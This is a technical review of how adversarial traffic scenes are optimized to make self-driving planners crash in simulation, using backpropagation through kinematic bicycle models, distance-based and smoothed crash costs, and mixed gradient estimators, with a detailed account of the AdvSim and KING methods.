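# Optimizing adversarial traffic by backpropagation through differentiable vehicle models

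## Adversarial traffic and the vehicle model that carries the gradient

Adversarial traffic is simulated traffic in which some vehicles move in ways meant to make a self-driving system fail. A tester takes an ordinary scene, changes how one or more surrounding vehicles accelerate and steer, runs the self-driving system in the changed scene, and repeats this until a crash occurs or the computing budget runs out. The ego vehicle is the car under test. Its planner, which may be a neural network or a set of hand-written rules, chooses its future path. An adversary is a simulated road user whose motion the tester optimizes.

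The simplest way to find a harmful motion is to guess, run the simulation and keep the guesses that come closest to a crash. Another way is to use calculus on the vehicle model, a few equations that compute a vehicle's path from its acceleration and steering. Because these equations are differentiable, a computer can use backpropagation, the procedure that also trains neural networks, to calculate how a small change to any control at any moment would change the path and therefore the distance to a crash.

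### Why testers go looking for crashes

Recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful. To build *WOD-E2E*, a collection of hard scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran automated filters over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs and kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then discarded roughly 70% of those, leaving about 0.03%. Most of the remaining miles are not near-crashes. The filters selected construction zones, debris and special vehicles as well as cars cutting in, and a competent planner handles many such scenes without trouble. The share of a log that would make a particular planner fail must be even smaller.

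Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that proving a vehicle safe by ordinary driving would take hundreds of millions of miles. Finding each failure takes more miles as planners improve, because better planners fail less often. The rarity of dangerous events also makes training harder. Liu and Feng consider a learning problem in which only a fraction 10^(−r) of the data, the dangerous part, contributes to the training signal. Under an independence assumption that they expect to hold roughly at the start of training, the variance of the estimated gradient is at least 10^r times what it would be if the estimate used only the dangerous data, which means at least a million times for one-in-a-million events.

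Generated crashes get around the shortage of real ones. However, a search that ends in a collision shows only that the planner can fail in that situation, not how often the situation would occur in real traffic.

Researchers mostly use adversarial traffic to test and train driving systems, looking for failures to fix rather than modelling malicious drivers, but the mathematics is that of an attack. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022), the best-known of the gradient methods, describes the task as a "kinematically constrained adversarial attack". In the classic attack on an image classifier, the attacker follows a gradient to adjust pixels slightly until the classifier gives a wrong answer. In traffic, the adversary's controls replace the pixels, and a measure of closeness to a collision replaces the classification error.

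The benefit of retraining a planner on adversarial scenes is less clear than the ability of those scenes to expose its failures. In *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), a neural planner called P3 crashed in 32.0% of the generated scenes, and in 17.7% after retraining on similar scenes. On unmodified scenes, its crash rate fell from 8.5% to 7.3%. But retraining on hard scenes picked from real logs instead had already reduced the rates to 21.1% on generated scenes and 7.0% on unmodified ones, so the generated scenes helped mainly against other generated scenes. The more recent *CriticalScenes* (2026) improves on this training data by pairing each constructed collision course with a demonstration of how to avoid it.

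### Who reacts, and what the tester can see

In open loop, the planner's actions don't affect its next observations. It may produce a single plan for the next few seconds, or the tester may score it moment by moment against a recording. In closed loop, the planner's actions move the ego vehicle, the simulator computes new observations from the new positions, and the planner plans again. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino et al., 2023), a differentiable simulator built on Waymo's recordings, computes all its metrics in closed loop for this reason.

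Closed loop in this sense concerns the planner, and the other vehicles need not react. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, has the surrounding vehicles replay recorded paths while the ego vehicle receives newly simulated observations. Similarly, an optimized adversary usually follows a fixed sequence of controls during a run, and the optimizer revises the sequence only between runs.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between planners' open-loop scores on NAVSIM, which judges four-second plans, and their closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive. It suggests that the remaining gap may arise because small deviations that are harmless over four seconds compound over routes of several minutes. The gap matters more than the correlation suggests when the aim is to cause a crash, because an open-loop crash is an overlap between the adversary's path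 and a plan that the ego vehicle might have dropped half a second later.

White-box access to a planner means enough access to its internals to compute its gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term more broadly, for an attacker who knows the whole system, including its training data, but computing gradients requires only the network and its weights. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) assume white-box access in *AdvDO* to see what a powerful adversary could do. Black-box search uses only the outcomes of simulations. It proposes a motion, runs the planner, records a score, and then proposes another motion.

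The tester writes the equations that move the adversary and can therefore always differentiate them, even if the planner is a closed commercial product. Gradient methods are interesting in large part for how far the search can get with gradients from those equations alone.

### AdvSim: the same description, searched without gradients

Later gradient methods took their representation of an adversary from AdvSim, by Wang and colleagues. AdvSim represents each adversary as a sequence of states of a kinematic bicycle model, a simple motion model that merges the wheels of each axle into one. It varies the acceleration and the rate of change of the path's curvature at every time step, and makes small changes to the starting position, heading and speed. Earlier searches had often varied coarser quantities, such as a route or an initial speed. A sequence of controls can express a nudge toward the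 next lane, or braking a second too late, and still yield a path that a car could roughly drive.

AdvSim's search treats the planner as a black box. AdvSim first samples 200,000 candidate trajectories for the chosen vehicle and discards those that leave the road, hit another road user or hit the path that the human driver of the ego vehicle actually took. The last filter ensures that every scene has at least one feasible ego trajectory that avoids the crash. A search algorithm then proposes a set of controls, the bicycle model turns them into a trajectory, and AdvSim replaces that trajectory with the nearest remaining candidate. A LiDAR simulator updates the laser scans to match. The planner receives one second of these scans and returns a five-second plan in open loop, and the search algorithm receives a score for how bad the plan was.

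Wang and colleagues compared five search algorithms on P3, which crashed in 8.5% of the original scenes. Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next trial, raised this to 28.5% with 75 queries per scene. A genetic algorithm reached 23.3% but needed 1,600 queries. Two methods that estimate a gradient from differences between scores did worse, at 19.1% with 400 queries and 14.6% with 100. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the score not varying smoothly with the controls. The swap for the nearest stored trajectory probably contributes, because a small change in the controls may select the same trajectory or jump to a different one. The results of these two methods are therefore weak evidence about exact derivatives of the vehicle model, which AdvSim never computed.

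The search seems to become less effective as the search space grows. P3 crashed in 32.0% of scenes with one adversary, 33.5% with two, and only 26.9% with five, although more adversaries should create more ways to cause a crash. Wang and colleagues suspect that the finite sample of trajectories leaves too few plausible combinations. Cao and colleagues call black-box search of this kind slow and unreliable.

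### The kinematic bicycle model

Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, write the bicycle model for the vehicle's centre of gravity. Moving the reference point back to the rear axle removes one angle from their equations. In discrete time, with steps of length dt, the model is then:

```
x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t) cos ψ(t) dt
y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t) sin ψ(t) dt
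ψ(t+1) = ψ(t) + (v(t) / L) tan δ(t) dt
v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t) dt
```

Here x and y are the coordinates of the rear axle's midpoint, ψ is the heading, v is the speed, and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The controls are the acceleration a and the front wheel's steering angle δ. Applying the four updates repeatedly from a known starting state produces a rollout, the sequence of states that makes up the adversary's trajectory.

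Published versions differ in small ways. Fu and colleagues use acceleration and curvature as controls, where curvature equals tan δ / L in the notation above, and add the term ½a dt² to the distance covered. Polack and colleagues control the steering rate, so the wheel angle cannot jump from one step to the next, as it can in the four lines above.

### Backpropagation through a rollout

Write s(t) for the state (x, y, ψ, v) and u(t) for the controls (a, δ). Two small matrices describe how one step responds to small changes. The Jacobian A(t) holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to the present state:

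```
        x    y    ψ              v
x       1    0    −v sin ψ dt    cos ψ dt
y       0    1     v cos ψ dt    sin ψ dt
ψ       0    0     1             (tan δ / L) dt
v       0    0     0             1
```

The other Jacobian, B(t), holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to the controls. It has only two nonzero entries. The derivative of the next speed with respect to acceleration is dt, and the derivative of the next heading with respect to steering angle is v dt / (L cos² δ).

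A control applied at step k reaches a later state s(t) through every step in between, so the chain rule gives a product of matrices:

```
ds(t)/du(k) = A(t−1) · A(t−2) · … · A(k+1) · B(k)
```

Suppose now that a cost C measures how far the trajectory is from producing a crash. Its derivative with respect to u(k) is the sum, over all later steps, of the cost's sensitivity to each state times this product. No program multiplies out the products one by one. Backpropagation through time starts at the last step with the row vector λ(T) = ∂C/∂s(T) and works backwards:

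```
λ(t)     = ∂C/∂s(t) + λ(t+1) · A(t)
dC/du(t) = λ(t+1) · B(t)
```

One forward rollout and one backward sweep yield the derivatives with respect to every control. For a single adversary over 80 steps, estimating these 160 derivatives by changing one control at a time would take 160 extra simulations, each with its own run of the planner. The number of simulations avoided grows with the number of adversaries and the length of the scene, the same conditions under which AdvSim's search had difficulty.

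The matrix A(t) is also upper triangular with ones on the diagonal, and so is any product of such matrices. Gradients passed back through the vehicle model therefore do not grow or shrink exponentially, as they can in a long chain of neural network layers. With bounded speeds and steering angles, they grow at most with the square of the number of steps. These limits apply to the adversary's own motion, but they are no longer guaranteed if the cost also depends on the ego vehicle's reaction, because the chain then includes the planner's derivatives.

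### A worked example

Take an adversary that drives straight ahead at constant speed, with ψ = 0 and δ = 0. The product of Jacobians then collapses, because each factor simply adds the same small shift. An acceleration at step k raises the speed for the remaining T − k − 1 position updates, so the final forward position changes by

```
(T − k − 1) dt²              metres per m/s² of acceleration
```

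Steering at step k turns the heading by (v/L) dt per radian, and at each remaining update the car moves sideways by v dt times that turn. The final sideways position changes by

```
(v² / L)(T − k − 1) dt²      metres per radian of steering
```

With the time grid of Hanselmann and colleagues, 80 steps of a quarter of a second, and with a speed of 10 m/s and a wheelbase of 2.9 m, a control at the very first step moves the final position by about 4.9 m per m/s² and about 170 m per radian. The steering figure is easier to picture per degree:

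| Step k | Updates remaining | Forward shift per m/s² | Sideways shift per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 4.9 m | 3.0 m |
| 20 | 59 | 3.7 m | 2.2 m |
| 40 | 39 | 2.4 m | 1.5 m |
| 60 | 19 | 1.2 m | 0.7 m |
| 79 | 0 | 0 m | 0 m |

One degree of steering, held for a quarter of a second at the start and never corrected, puts the car most of a lane's width off its line 20 seconds later, because the car keeps its new heading. The same steering near the end has almost no time to move the car off its line. A gradient step on a cost measured at the end of the scene therefore changes the controls in the opening seconds most, and tends to bend the path early instead of producing a late swerve. A cost that also counts distances along the way spreads the changes somewhat more evenly, but early controls still affect more of the states in the sum.

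The gap between 170 and 4.9 comes partly from the units. For small angles, steering by δ at speed v produces a sideways acceleration of v²δ/L, so a full radian at 10 m/s would mean about 34 m/s², or three and a half times gravity. Per unit of acceleration, the two formulas are identical. But an optimizer that applies one step size to both controls will change the steering far more than the speed unless it rescales the gradients. Both figures are also slopes at the starting trajectory, which predict the effect of a one-degree steering change well but that of a violent turn poorly, so the optimizer has to recompute them after every update.

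### What the equations guarantee and what they leave out

The vehicle model rules out some unrealistic motion. The rear axle always moves in the direction the car is pointing, so an adversary cannot slide sideways into the next lane. It also cannot jump from place to place, because each position differs from the last only by the distance covered in one step. Optimizing the positions directly would not guarantee either constraint.

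The kinematic bicycle model leaves out tyres and weight, so the car goes wherever the front wheel points, at any speed and on any surface. Polack and colleagues compared the model with a fuller vehicle simulation, which includes tyre slip and the shift of load between the wheels, and found it valid as long as sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is gravitational acceleration. On a dry road with μ near 1, this limits the steering angle of the car in the worked example to about 8 degrees at 10 m/s and about 2 degrees at 20 m/s. *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) warns that planners relying on the kinematic model can produce paths that no car could follow. In a crash search, such an error looks like a success because the planner under test appears to fail against a swerve that a real adversary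 could not make.

Human intent is missing as well. A driver who steers into a plainly visible car for no reason satisfies all four equations.

Limits on the controls have to come from outside the model. In AdvSim, Wang and colleagues allow accelerations up to 2 m/s² in either direction, curvature up to 0.2 per metre and sideways acceleration up to 3 m/s². In Waymax, Fu and colleagues set the limits at 6 m/s² and 0.3 per metre, roughly the largest values in recorded driving. In the worked example, the strongest permitted acceleration in the first quarter-second shifts the final position by about 10 m under the AdvSim limit and about 30 m under the Waymax limit.

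Separate limits on each control also permit unrealistic motion. A curvature of 0.3 per metre is an ordinary tight turn at walking pace, but at 10 m/s it implies a sideways acceleration of 30 m/s², around three times gravity. Preventing this requires a limit that ties curvature to speed, such as AdvSim's cap on sideways acceleration or the 0.5μg rule. In a gradient search, such limits can be penalties added to the objective, which the optimizer may still incur to get closer to a crash, or hard bounds enforced after each update, and Cao and colleagues use both.

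## Replacing a crash with a cost that has a gradient

The backward sweep through a rollout starts from the derivative of the cost with respect to the adversary's state. If that derivative is zero, every derivative computed from it is zero, however good the vehicle model. The most obvious cost has this defect. It is 0 if the cars' bounding boxes, the rectangles drawn around them, ever overlap and 1 if they never do. If the adversary passes 3 m from the ego vehicle, a slightly different steering angle makes it pass at 2.9 m or 3.1 m, but the cost is still 1. The gradient is also zero during a crash, because the boxes still overlap after a small change. The cost changes only where the boxes begin to touch, and it has no derivative there because it jumps.

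Physics simulators in which bodies interact only by touching have the same problem. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) identifies two basic obstacles to using their gradients: contact makes the gradients wrong, and without contact there are none.

### Distance between the boxes

The usual fix is to minimize a distance. Let d(t) be the shortest distance between the two vehicles' bounding boxes at step t. Moving the adversary one metre straight towards the ego vehicle reduces d(t) by one metre, whether the gap is 2 m or 50 m, so the gradient gives the optimizer a usable direction even when the vehicles are far apart.

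The shortest distance between two cars' boxes provides a useful gradient only while there is a gap between them. Once the boxes overlap, the distance is zero however deep the overlap. *Differentiable Collision Detection* (Montaut, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2022) uses a signed distance, which becomes negative when the shapes overlap. Its size is then the penetration depth, the length of the smallest shift that would separate them. *Differentiable Collision Detection for a Set of Convex Primitives* (Tracy, Howell and Manchester, 2022) instead computes the factor by which both shapes must grow or shrink about their own centres until they just touch. This factor is above 1 for separate shapes and below 1 for overlapping ones. For two parallel cars side by side, each 2 m wide, it is half the distance between their centres in metres, so 3 m gives 1.5 and 1.5 m gives 0.75.

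Robot planners often have to move overlapping bodies apart, so they need a distance term that still has a gradient during overlap. A crash search needs this less because it has already succeeded once the vehicles' boxes overlap. The zero gradient can still matter if the tester adds penalties for unrealistic driving. Those penalties keep changing the controls after the distance term stops doing so, and may move the adversary back until it only grazes the ego vehicle.

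The distance between the cars' centres avoids the flat region but ignores the cars' shape. Two cars 4.5 m long and 2 m wide with centres 3 m apart clearly miss each other if they are side by side, but collide if they are nose to tail.

### Kinks

The distance between boxes is continuous but has kinks, where its slope changes abruptly. One arises when the adversary drives exactly parallel to the ego vehicle in the next lane. Many points on the facing sides are then equally close, so the closest pair is not unique, as Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) point out in *Novel Algorithms for Smoothly Differentiable and Efficiently Vectorizable Contact Manifold Construction*. Turning the adversary slightly towards the ego vehicle brings its front corner closer, and turning it slightly away brings its rear corner closer. The distance shrinks either way, so no single slope with respect to heading is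 correct.

Corners cause a related problem. In an example with two squares, *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method* (2024) reports that the gradient of the distance abruptly turns by 90 degrees when the closest point moves from one face to the next. The turn is this abrupt only when the squares almost touch. With a larger gap, the gradient turns gradually around the corner, over an arc about one and a half times as long as the gap. Adding a small smoothing term to the calculation of the closest points makes the turn gradual even at such small gaps. Covering each car with a few circles removes the corners, but the tester must then take the smallest distance over all pairs of circles, which also has kinks.

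The closest approach is the minimum of the distance d(t) over time, so backpropagation sends the entire gradient to the one time step at which the cars are nearest. When a different step becomes the nearest, the gradient switches abruptly to that step. Similarly, with a minimum over several adversaries, only the nearest vehicle receives a gradient and the rest keep their current controls. This is often convenient because one crash is enough. But the nearest vehicle may be unable to reach the ego vehicle, perhaps because a barrier separates them, and the search then uses its iterations on a car that cannot cause a crash.

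Kinks in the cost do less harm than jumps, because the slope on each side of a kink is correct. An optimizer may alternate between the two sides for a while, but the gradient still gives it a direction.

### Which moments should count

A rollout produces one distance per step, and the tester has to combine them into a single number. The average is smooth across time but gives a moment of contact no more weight than any other moment. The closest approach measures what the tester wants but has the kinks just described. The soft minimum lies between them:

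```
softmin = −(1/b) log( mean over t of exp(−b d(t)) )
```

The parameter b, in inverse metres, controls the smoothing. As b approaches zero, the soft minimum approaches the average distance, and as b grows, it approaches the smallest distance. Each time step receives a share of the gradient proportional to exp(−b d(t)), so steps with smaller distances receive more.

In an invented example, two trajectories have five steps each. In trajectory A, the distances between the adversary and the ego vehicle are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 m, so the adversary hits the ego vehicle at the middle step. In trajectory B, the adversary stays 8 m away throughout. The optimizer minimizes the cost, so a lower score is better.

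| Cost | A (crash) | B (no crash) | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 12 | 8 | B |
| Closest approach | 0 | 8 | A |
| Soft minimum, b = 1 | 1.6 | 8 | A |
| Soft minimum, b = 0.1 | 9.1 | 8 | B |

Minimizing the average distance would produce an adversary that follows the ego vehicle at a steady distance. The soft minimum with b = 0.1 has the same fault, because it puts only half of its weight on the moment of impact in A. The order reverses at b ≈ 0.14, a smoothing length 1/b of about 7 m. When the smoothing length is comparable to the near-miss distances, near misses score about as well as crashes.

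The right value of b also depends on the length of the scene. If a trajectory touches the ego vehicle at one of T steps and stays far away at the others, its soft minimum is about (log T)/b. This is lower than the soft minimum of a steady near miss at distance D only if b is greater than (log T)/D. With 80 steps, b must exceed 0.55 when D is 8 m and 2.2 when D is 2 m.

Very large values of b bring the kinks back. If the adversary passes the ego vehicle twice, at 3.0 m and 3.1 m, b = 1 splits the gradient 52 to 48 between the two passes, while b = 100 gives almost all of it to the closer one. A tester can start with a small b and raise it during the search. Only the original yes-or-no test can establish that a crash happened, because a car that merely stays close can also have a low cost. KING also minimizes a distance-based cost, and later work showed that this cost can fail on recorded traffic.

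### Averaging over random perturbations

Another repair keeps the yes-or-no test and adds noise to the controls. Let crash(u) be 1 if the controls u lead to a crash and 0 if they do not. Add random noise σw to the controls, where w contains one independent standard normal number per control, and average the outcomes:

```
P(u)  = E[ crash(u + σw) ]
∇P(u) = (1/σ) E[ crash(u + σw) · w ]
```

P, the probability of a crash under the noise, varies smoothly with u even though each outcome is 0 or 1. The second line gives the gradient of P without differentiating anything. The tester runs the simulation many times and averages the perturbations, counting those from runs without a crash as zero. If crashes tend to come from runs with harder early braking, the estimate points towards harder early braking.

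Montaut and colleagues use randomized smoothing to differentiate collision detection itself, by rerunning a standard algorithm on randomly shifted shapes. Applied to traffic, randomized smoothing is a form of black-box search.

The smoothed probability has a slope everywhere, but a finite number of runs can measure it only near a crash. Suppose a crash occurs whenever a single control, an acceleration, exceeds 1 m/s², and the tester starts from 0. With σ = 0.5 m/s², about 2.3% of runs crash, and a few hundred runs yield a rough gradient. With σ = 0.2 m/s², the threshold is five standard deviations away and about three runs in ten million crash, so the tester will almost certainly record no crashes. More noise lets the tester detect crashes from farther away, but it blurs the result and makes the driving less plausible. A distance cost is still useful alongside smoothing because it gives a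 direction from any starting point. Testers can also combine the two by averaging a distance over perturbed runs.

### A correct derivative with a wrong average

*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) examines when averaging exact gradients over the perturbed runs of a differentiable simulation improves on averaging outcomes. Both this paper and the 2026 re-examination of it described below study how robots learn control policies. Neither simulates traffic, so they bear on adversarial vehicles only by analogy. The mathematics carries over in one respect, because Suh and colleagues' formulation includes fixed sequences of inputs, the form an adversary's controls usually take.

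For such a sequence u and a cost f, they compare two estimates of the gradient of the average cost from N perturbed runs:

```
zeroth-order:  (1/N) Σ [ f(u + σwᵢ) − f(u) ] · wᵢ / σ
first-order:   (1/N) Σ ∇f(u + σwᵢ)
```

The zeroth-order estimate uses only the outcomes of the runs. Subtracting the noise-free outcome f(u) from each one reduces the estimate's variance without changing its average. The first-order estimate uses backpropagation in every run and usually has much lower variance when f is smooth.

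Suh and colleagues prove that the zeroth-order estimate is correct on average even if f jumps. Their proof for the first-order estimate requires dynamics without jumps and a smooth cost, and a step function shows why. Let f be 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. The smoothed cost has slope 0.4/σ at the threshold, but every perturbed run lands on a flat part of f and returns a gradient of zero, so the average is zero for any number of runs. The variance of these gradients is also zero, so a tester could not detect the error from their scatter.

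Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the first-order estimate correct in theory but hardly better in practice. Suh and colleagues use the term "empirical bias" for an estimate that is right on average but wrong in nearly every finite sample. Their basic example is a quantity that equals 1/β with a small probability β and is otherwise zero. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 1/β − 1. For β = 0.001, about 90% of batches of 100 samples contain only zeros, so both the estimate and its measured variance are zero. A crash cost that is a very steep function of distance would behave the same way.

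The errors affect which solution an optimizer reaches as well as how fast it gets there. In one task, a ball must strike a pivoting bar to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Aiming nearer the edge transfers more, until the ball misses the bar. The first-order method went past the edge and never recovered, because its gradients did not reflect the sudden drop in momentum transfer there. The zeroth-order method settled at a safe distance from the edge. In a tennis task, where a controller with 21 parameters had to bounce balls towards a target over 200 time steps, the first-order method still missed many of the balls at the end of training.

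In *Bundled Contact Gradients*, Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026) work within the same limit when training a humanoid robot. They average gradients over nearby configurations wherever a foot strikes the ground hard, but they keep the contact model continuous because averaging derivatives cannot in general recover the effect of a discontinuity.

The kinematic bicycle model has no contact forces and no jumps, so any jump in a traffic simulation would have to come from the cost or the ego vehicle's planner. Suppose a rule-based planner brakes hard whenever the gap ahead falls below 10 m. At 10.1 m, the derivative is computed for an ego vehicle that keeps driving, and at 9.9 m for one that brakes. Neither derivative includes the effect of switching to braking, which may decide whether the cars collide.

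### Why gradients explode

Gradients can also fail by becoming too large. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces exploding gradients to the eigenvalues of each step's Jacobian, which measure how much the step stretches a small disturbance. Over 80 steps, a disturbance multiplied by 1.1 at each step grows about 2,000-fold, while one multiplied by 0.9 shrinks to less than a thousandth of its original size and the gradient vanishes.

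Metz and colleagues found that, for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, the average cost over random runs changed smoothly with the controller's parameters, but the variance of the gradients grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging N runs reduces the scatter only by a factor of √N, so the number of runs needed to offset this growth is also exponential. Black-box (zeroth-order) estimates of the same gradient can then be more accurate, because they don't multiply the Jacobians. Suh and colleagues show that if the cost is bounded, the variance of these estimates grows at most in proportion to the number of steps times the number of controls per step, regardless of how large the derivatives are.

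Suh and colleagues distinguish two causes of very large gradients. In a chaotic system such as a double pendulum, moderate amplification accumulates over many steps. In a stiff system, a single step can have a huge derivative. They simulated one block pushing another through a spring-like contact and found that first-order gradients worked better with a soft spring (stiffness 10), while zeroth-order gradients worked better with a stiff one (stiffness 1,000).

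The bicycle model causes neither problem, so in traffic the risk comes from the planner's derivatives, which matter when the gradient also passes through the ego vehicle's reaction. If the planner overreacts to small changes in the scene, it could amplify them at every step. A planner that steers gently back to its lane would damp them.

More recent evidence suggests that the explosion may be confined to very few samples. In *∇Mimic*, Lu and Chen (2026) trained a simulated humanoid with exact gradients, using batches of 131,072 samples. In the update that halted one training run of an earlier first-order method, a single sample's gradient was 2.2 billion times the median, while the median itself had hardly changed. Lu and Chen limit each sample's gradient to three times the batch median. Runs with this limit reached a tracking score of 0.855 out of 1. Without it, one of three runs diverged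 and the other two reached 0.562. A tester who optimizes one scene at a time has no batch median to compare a gradient with, but one who optimizes many scenes in parallel could apply the same limit.

### Mixing the two estimates

Suh and colleagues propose to combine the estimates, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on the first-order one and 1 − α on the zeroth-order one. If scatter were the only concern, the best choice would be inverse-variance weighting:

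```
α = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁)
```

Here V₀ and V₁ are the measured variances of the zeroth-order and first-order estimates. At a jump V₁ looks small, so this rule gives the first-order estimate a large weight where it is wrong. Their method, AoBG, therefore limits α according to how much the two estimates differ. It requires ε + αB ≤ γ, where B is the size of the difference, ε is the uncertainty of the zeroth-order estimate, and γ is the error the user will tolerate. If ε alone exceeds γ, the method uses only zeroth-order information. On the momentum and tennis tasks it avoided the failures of the first-order method, and in tennis it converged slightly faster than the zeroth-order one.

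AoBG's weakness is that γ has to be tuned for each task. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments and needed values from 0.005 to 100 million. AoBG also rejected first-order gradients too readily when it had few samples. In a task where a thrown ball may hit a wall, reducing the sample from 1,000 runs to 10 made it stop using them even where the cost was smooth. In the soft-spring pushing task, with only 3 runs per update, it fell back on zeroth-order estimates and progressed more slowly than it could have with first-order ones.

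Their alternative, DDCG, looks for jumps by comparing two variances. It uses inverse-variance weighting if

```
V[∇f] + ε  ≥  2(1 − c) V[f] / σ² − 2 ‖mean ∇f‖²
```

and only the zeroth-order estimate otherwise. V[∇f] is the variance of the sampled gradients, V[f] is the variance of the sampled costs, ε now allows for error in the measured gradient variance, and c sets how far f may depart from a quadratic. If the costs vary widely, then either the average gradient must be large or the gradients must vary too. At the centre of the step function, V[f] is 1/4 and all the gradients are zero. With c = 0.3 the right side is 0.35/σ² and the left side is zero, so the test detects the jump. For a straight line the right side is negative and the test passes.

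Onoda and colleagues used c = 0.3 throughout, but values from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about equally well on their optimization tasks. DDCG matched or beat AoBG on the original tasks. In the friction and tennis tasks, the pure first-order method and inverse-variance weighting stalled, while DDCG and AoBG kept improving. DDCG's test also needs fewer runs than AoBG's. On a linear function of n variables, AoBG's statistic required about (n + 1)/2 times as many samples for the same relative precision. That factor would be about 80 for an adversary with 160 controls, although a traffic cost is not linear.

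They then asked whether jumps are the main difficulty in three ordinary robotics benchmarks, CartPole (a cart balancing a pole), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and Ant. To provoke the problem, they made ground contact 10 times stiffer than in earlier work for Ant and 50 times stiffer for Hopper. AoBG did not beat plain inverse-variance weighting on either robot, even after they tried values of γ from 10 to one million. A variant they call IVW-H, which has no test for jumps but computes a separate weight for every time step and every component of the action, gave the best returns on both. On CartPole, every method except the pure zeroth-order one did about equally well.

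Their results confirm the failure that Suh and colleagues described but suggest it is less common. On the standard benchmarks, the main obstacle was scatter, which better weighting was enough to overcome. In traffic, whether the failure occurs probably depends on the planner. Even the stiffened contacts in Ant and Hopper are very steep springs without true jumps, and a neural planner that responds smoothly to a distance cost may resemble them. A rule-based planner that switches from following to emergency braking is closer to the example of the ball and the wall. A tester with white-box access could apply the DDCG test to perturbed controls before relying on gradients through such a planner, since the test needs only the costs and gradients of the perturbed runs.

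## KING: how the method works

KING leaves the planner's derivatives out of its gradient, which avoids most of the problems that jumps and exploding gradients cause. The name refers to kinematics gradients, the derivatives of the vehicle model alone. Hanselmann and colleagues developed the method for CARLA, a driving simulator whose vehicle dynamics provide no derivatives. During the search, a kinematic bicycle model replaces those dynamics and moves both the ego vehicle and the adversaries.

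KING's main target is AIM-BEV, a neural planner that receives a grid of the scene from above. The grid covers the area ahead of the ego vehicle and to its sides with 192 by 192 cells, each 20 cm wide. It has separate layers for the road, the lanes and the other vehicles. The network returns four waypoints, which two controllers turn into throttle and steering commands. AIM-BEV learned to drive by imitating a rule-based expert that has access to the simulator's exact state.

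In outline, a search proceeds as follows:

```
controls ← those of the harmless starting traffic
repeat until the time budget runs out:
    roll out 80 steps, with the planner driving the ego vehicle
    if the run ended in a valid crash: stop
    compute the cost of the run
    backpropagate the cost to every adversary control
    update the controls with Adam
```

### Harmless traffic to start from

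The ego vehicle and one, two or four adversaries get routes through the same CARLA town. In *Supplementary Material for KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues choose adversary routes that start and end between 4 m and 100 m from the ego vehicle's route. The rule-based expert then drives each adversary along its route. It predicts the positions of all vehicles within 30 m, assuming constant throttle and steering, and brakes if a predicted bounding box overlaps the adversary's. The search starts from the expert's commands. Hanselmann and colleagues discard routes on which an adversary collides within the first 10 steps.

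Because the expert drives inside the same vehicle model, KING has the exact controls that produced the starting traffic. Recordings of real traffic usually contain only positions, headings and speeds. *ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) later adapted KING to such recordings, which requires first estimating controls that reproduce the recorded paths.

The starting traffic is slow, with the expert aiming for 4 m/s on ordinary roads and 5 m/s in intersections. At these speeds, one degree of steering in the first quarter-second shifts a car's final position by about half a metre, compared with 3 m in the earlier worked example at 10 m/s. Low speed also suits the kinematic bicycle model, because on a dry road the 0.5μg limit on sideways acceleration allows steering angles up to about 30 degrees at 5 m/s but only about 8 degrees at 10 m/s.

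### Eighty steps with the planner reacting

A run covers 20 seconds at four steps per second. At each step, a renderer produces the planner's observation from the current positions, the planner and its controllers choose the ego vehicle's throttle and steering, and the bicycle model moves all vehicles at once. The adversaries follow their stored commands whatever the ego vehicle does. With N adversaries and T = 80 steps, the method searches over N × T × 2 numbers, one throttle and one steering value per adversary and step.

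These numbers are commands on a scale from −1 to 1, so the vehicle model must also convert them into accelerations and wheel angles. KING uses a model that Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021) fitted to CARLA in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*. They recorded a car under random steering, throttle and braking, and adjusted the model until its ten-step rollouts matched the recordings. They kept the bicycle equations fixed and learned only the front and rear wheelbase, the conversion from steering command to wheel angle, and the conversion from throttle and brake to acceleration. Because so little of the model is learned, it also works in states outside the recordings, which a crash search is likely to reach.

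A run succeeds if the ego vehicle's bounding box overlaps an adversary's within the 80 steps. It fails if an adversary first leaves the drivable area or hits another adversary. These yes-or-no tests have no useful gradient, so the cost function has a continuous term for each.

### The three-part cost

Let d(i, j, t) be the shortest distance between the boxes of vehicles i and j at step t, with the ego vehicle as number 0. KING minimizes

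```
C = attraction + λ · repulsion + γ · off-road

attraction = min over i of  (1/T) Σₜ d(0, i, t)
repulsion  = −min( smallest d(i, j, t) over all pairs and steps, 1.25 m )
off-road   = (1/T) Σ over adversaries, steps and corners of  blurred(corner)
```

The pairs in the repulsion term are pairs of adversaries, and "blurred" is a smoothed map of the area off the road.

The attraction term averages each adversary's distance to the ego vehicle over the whole run and keeps only the lowest average. Every time step in the path of the adversary with that average therefore contributes to the gradient, and the other adversaries receive no gradient from this term. Hanselmann and colleagues chose the minimum to discourage scenes in which several vehicles leave their routes to converge on the ego vehicle.

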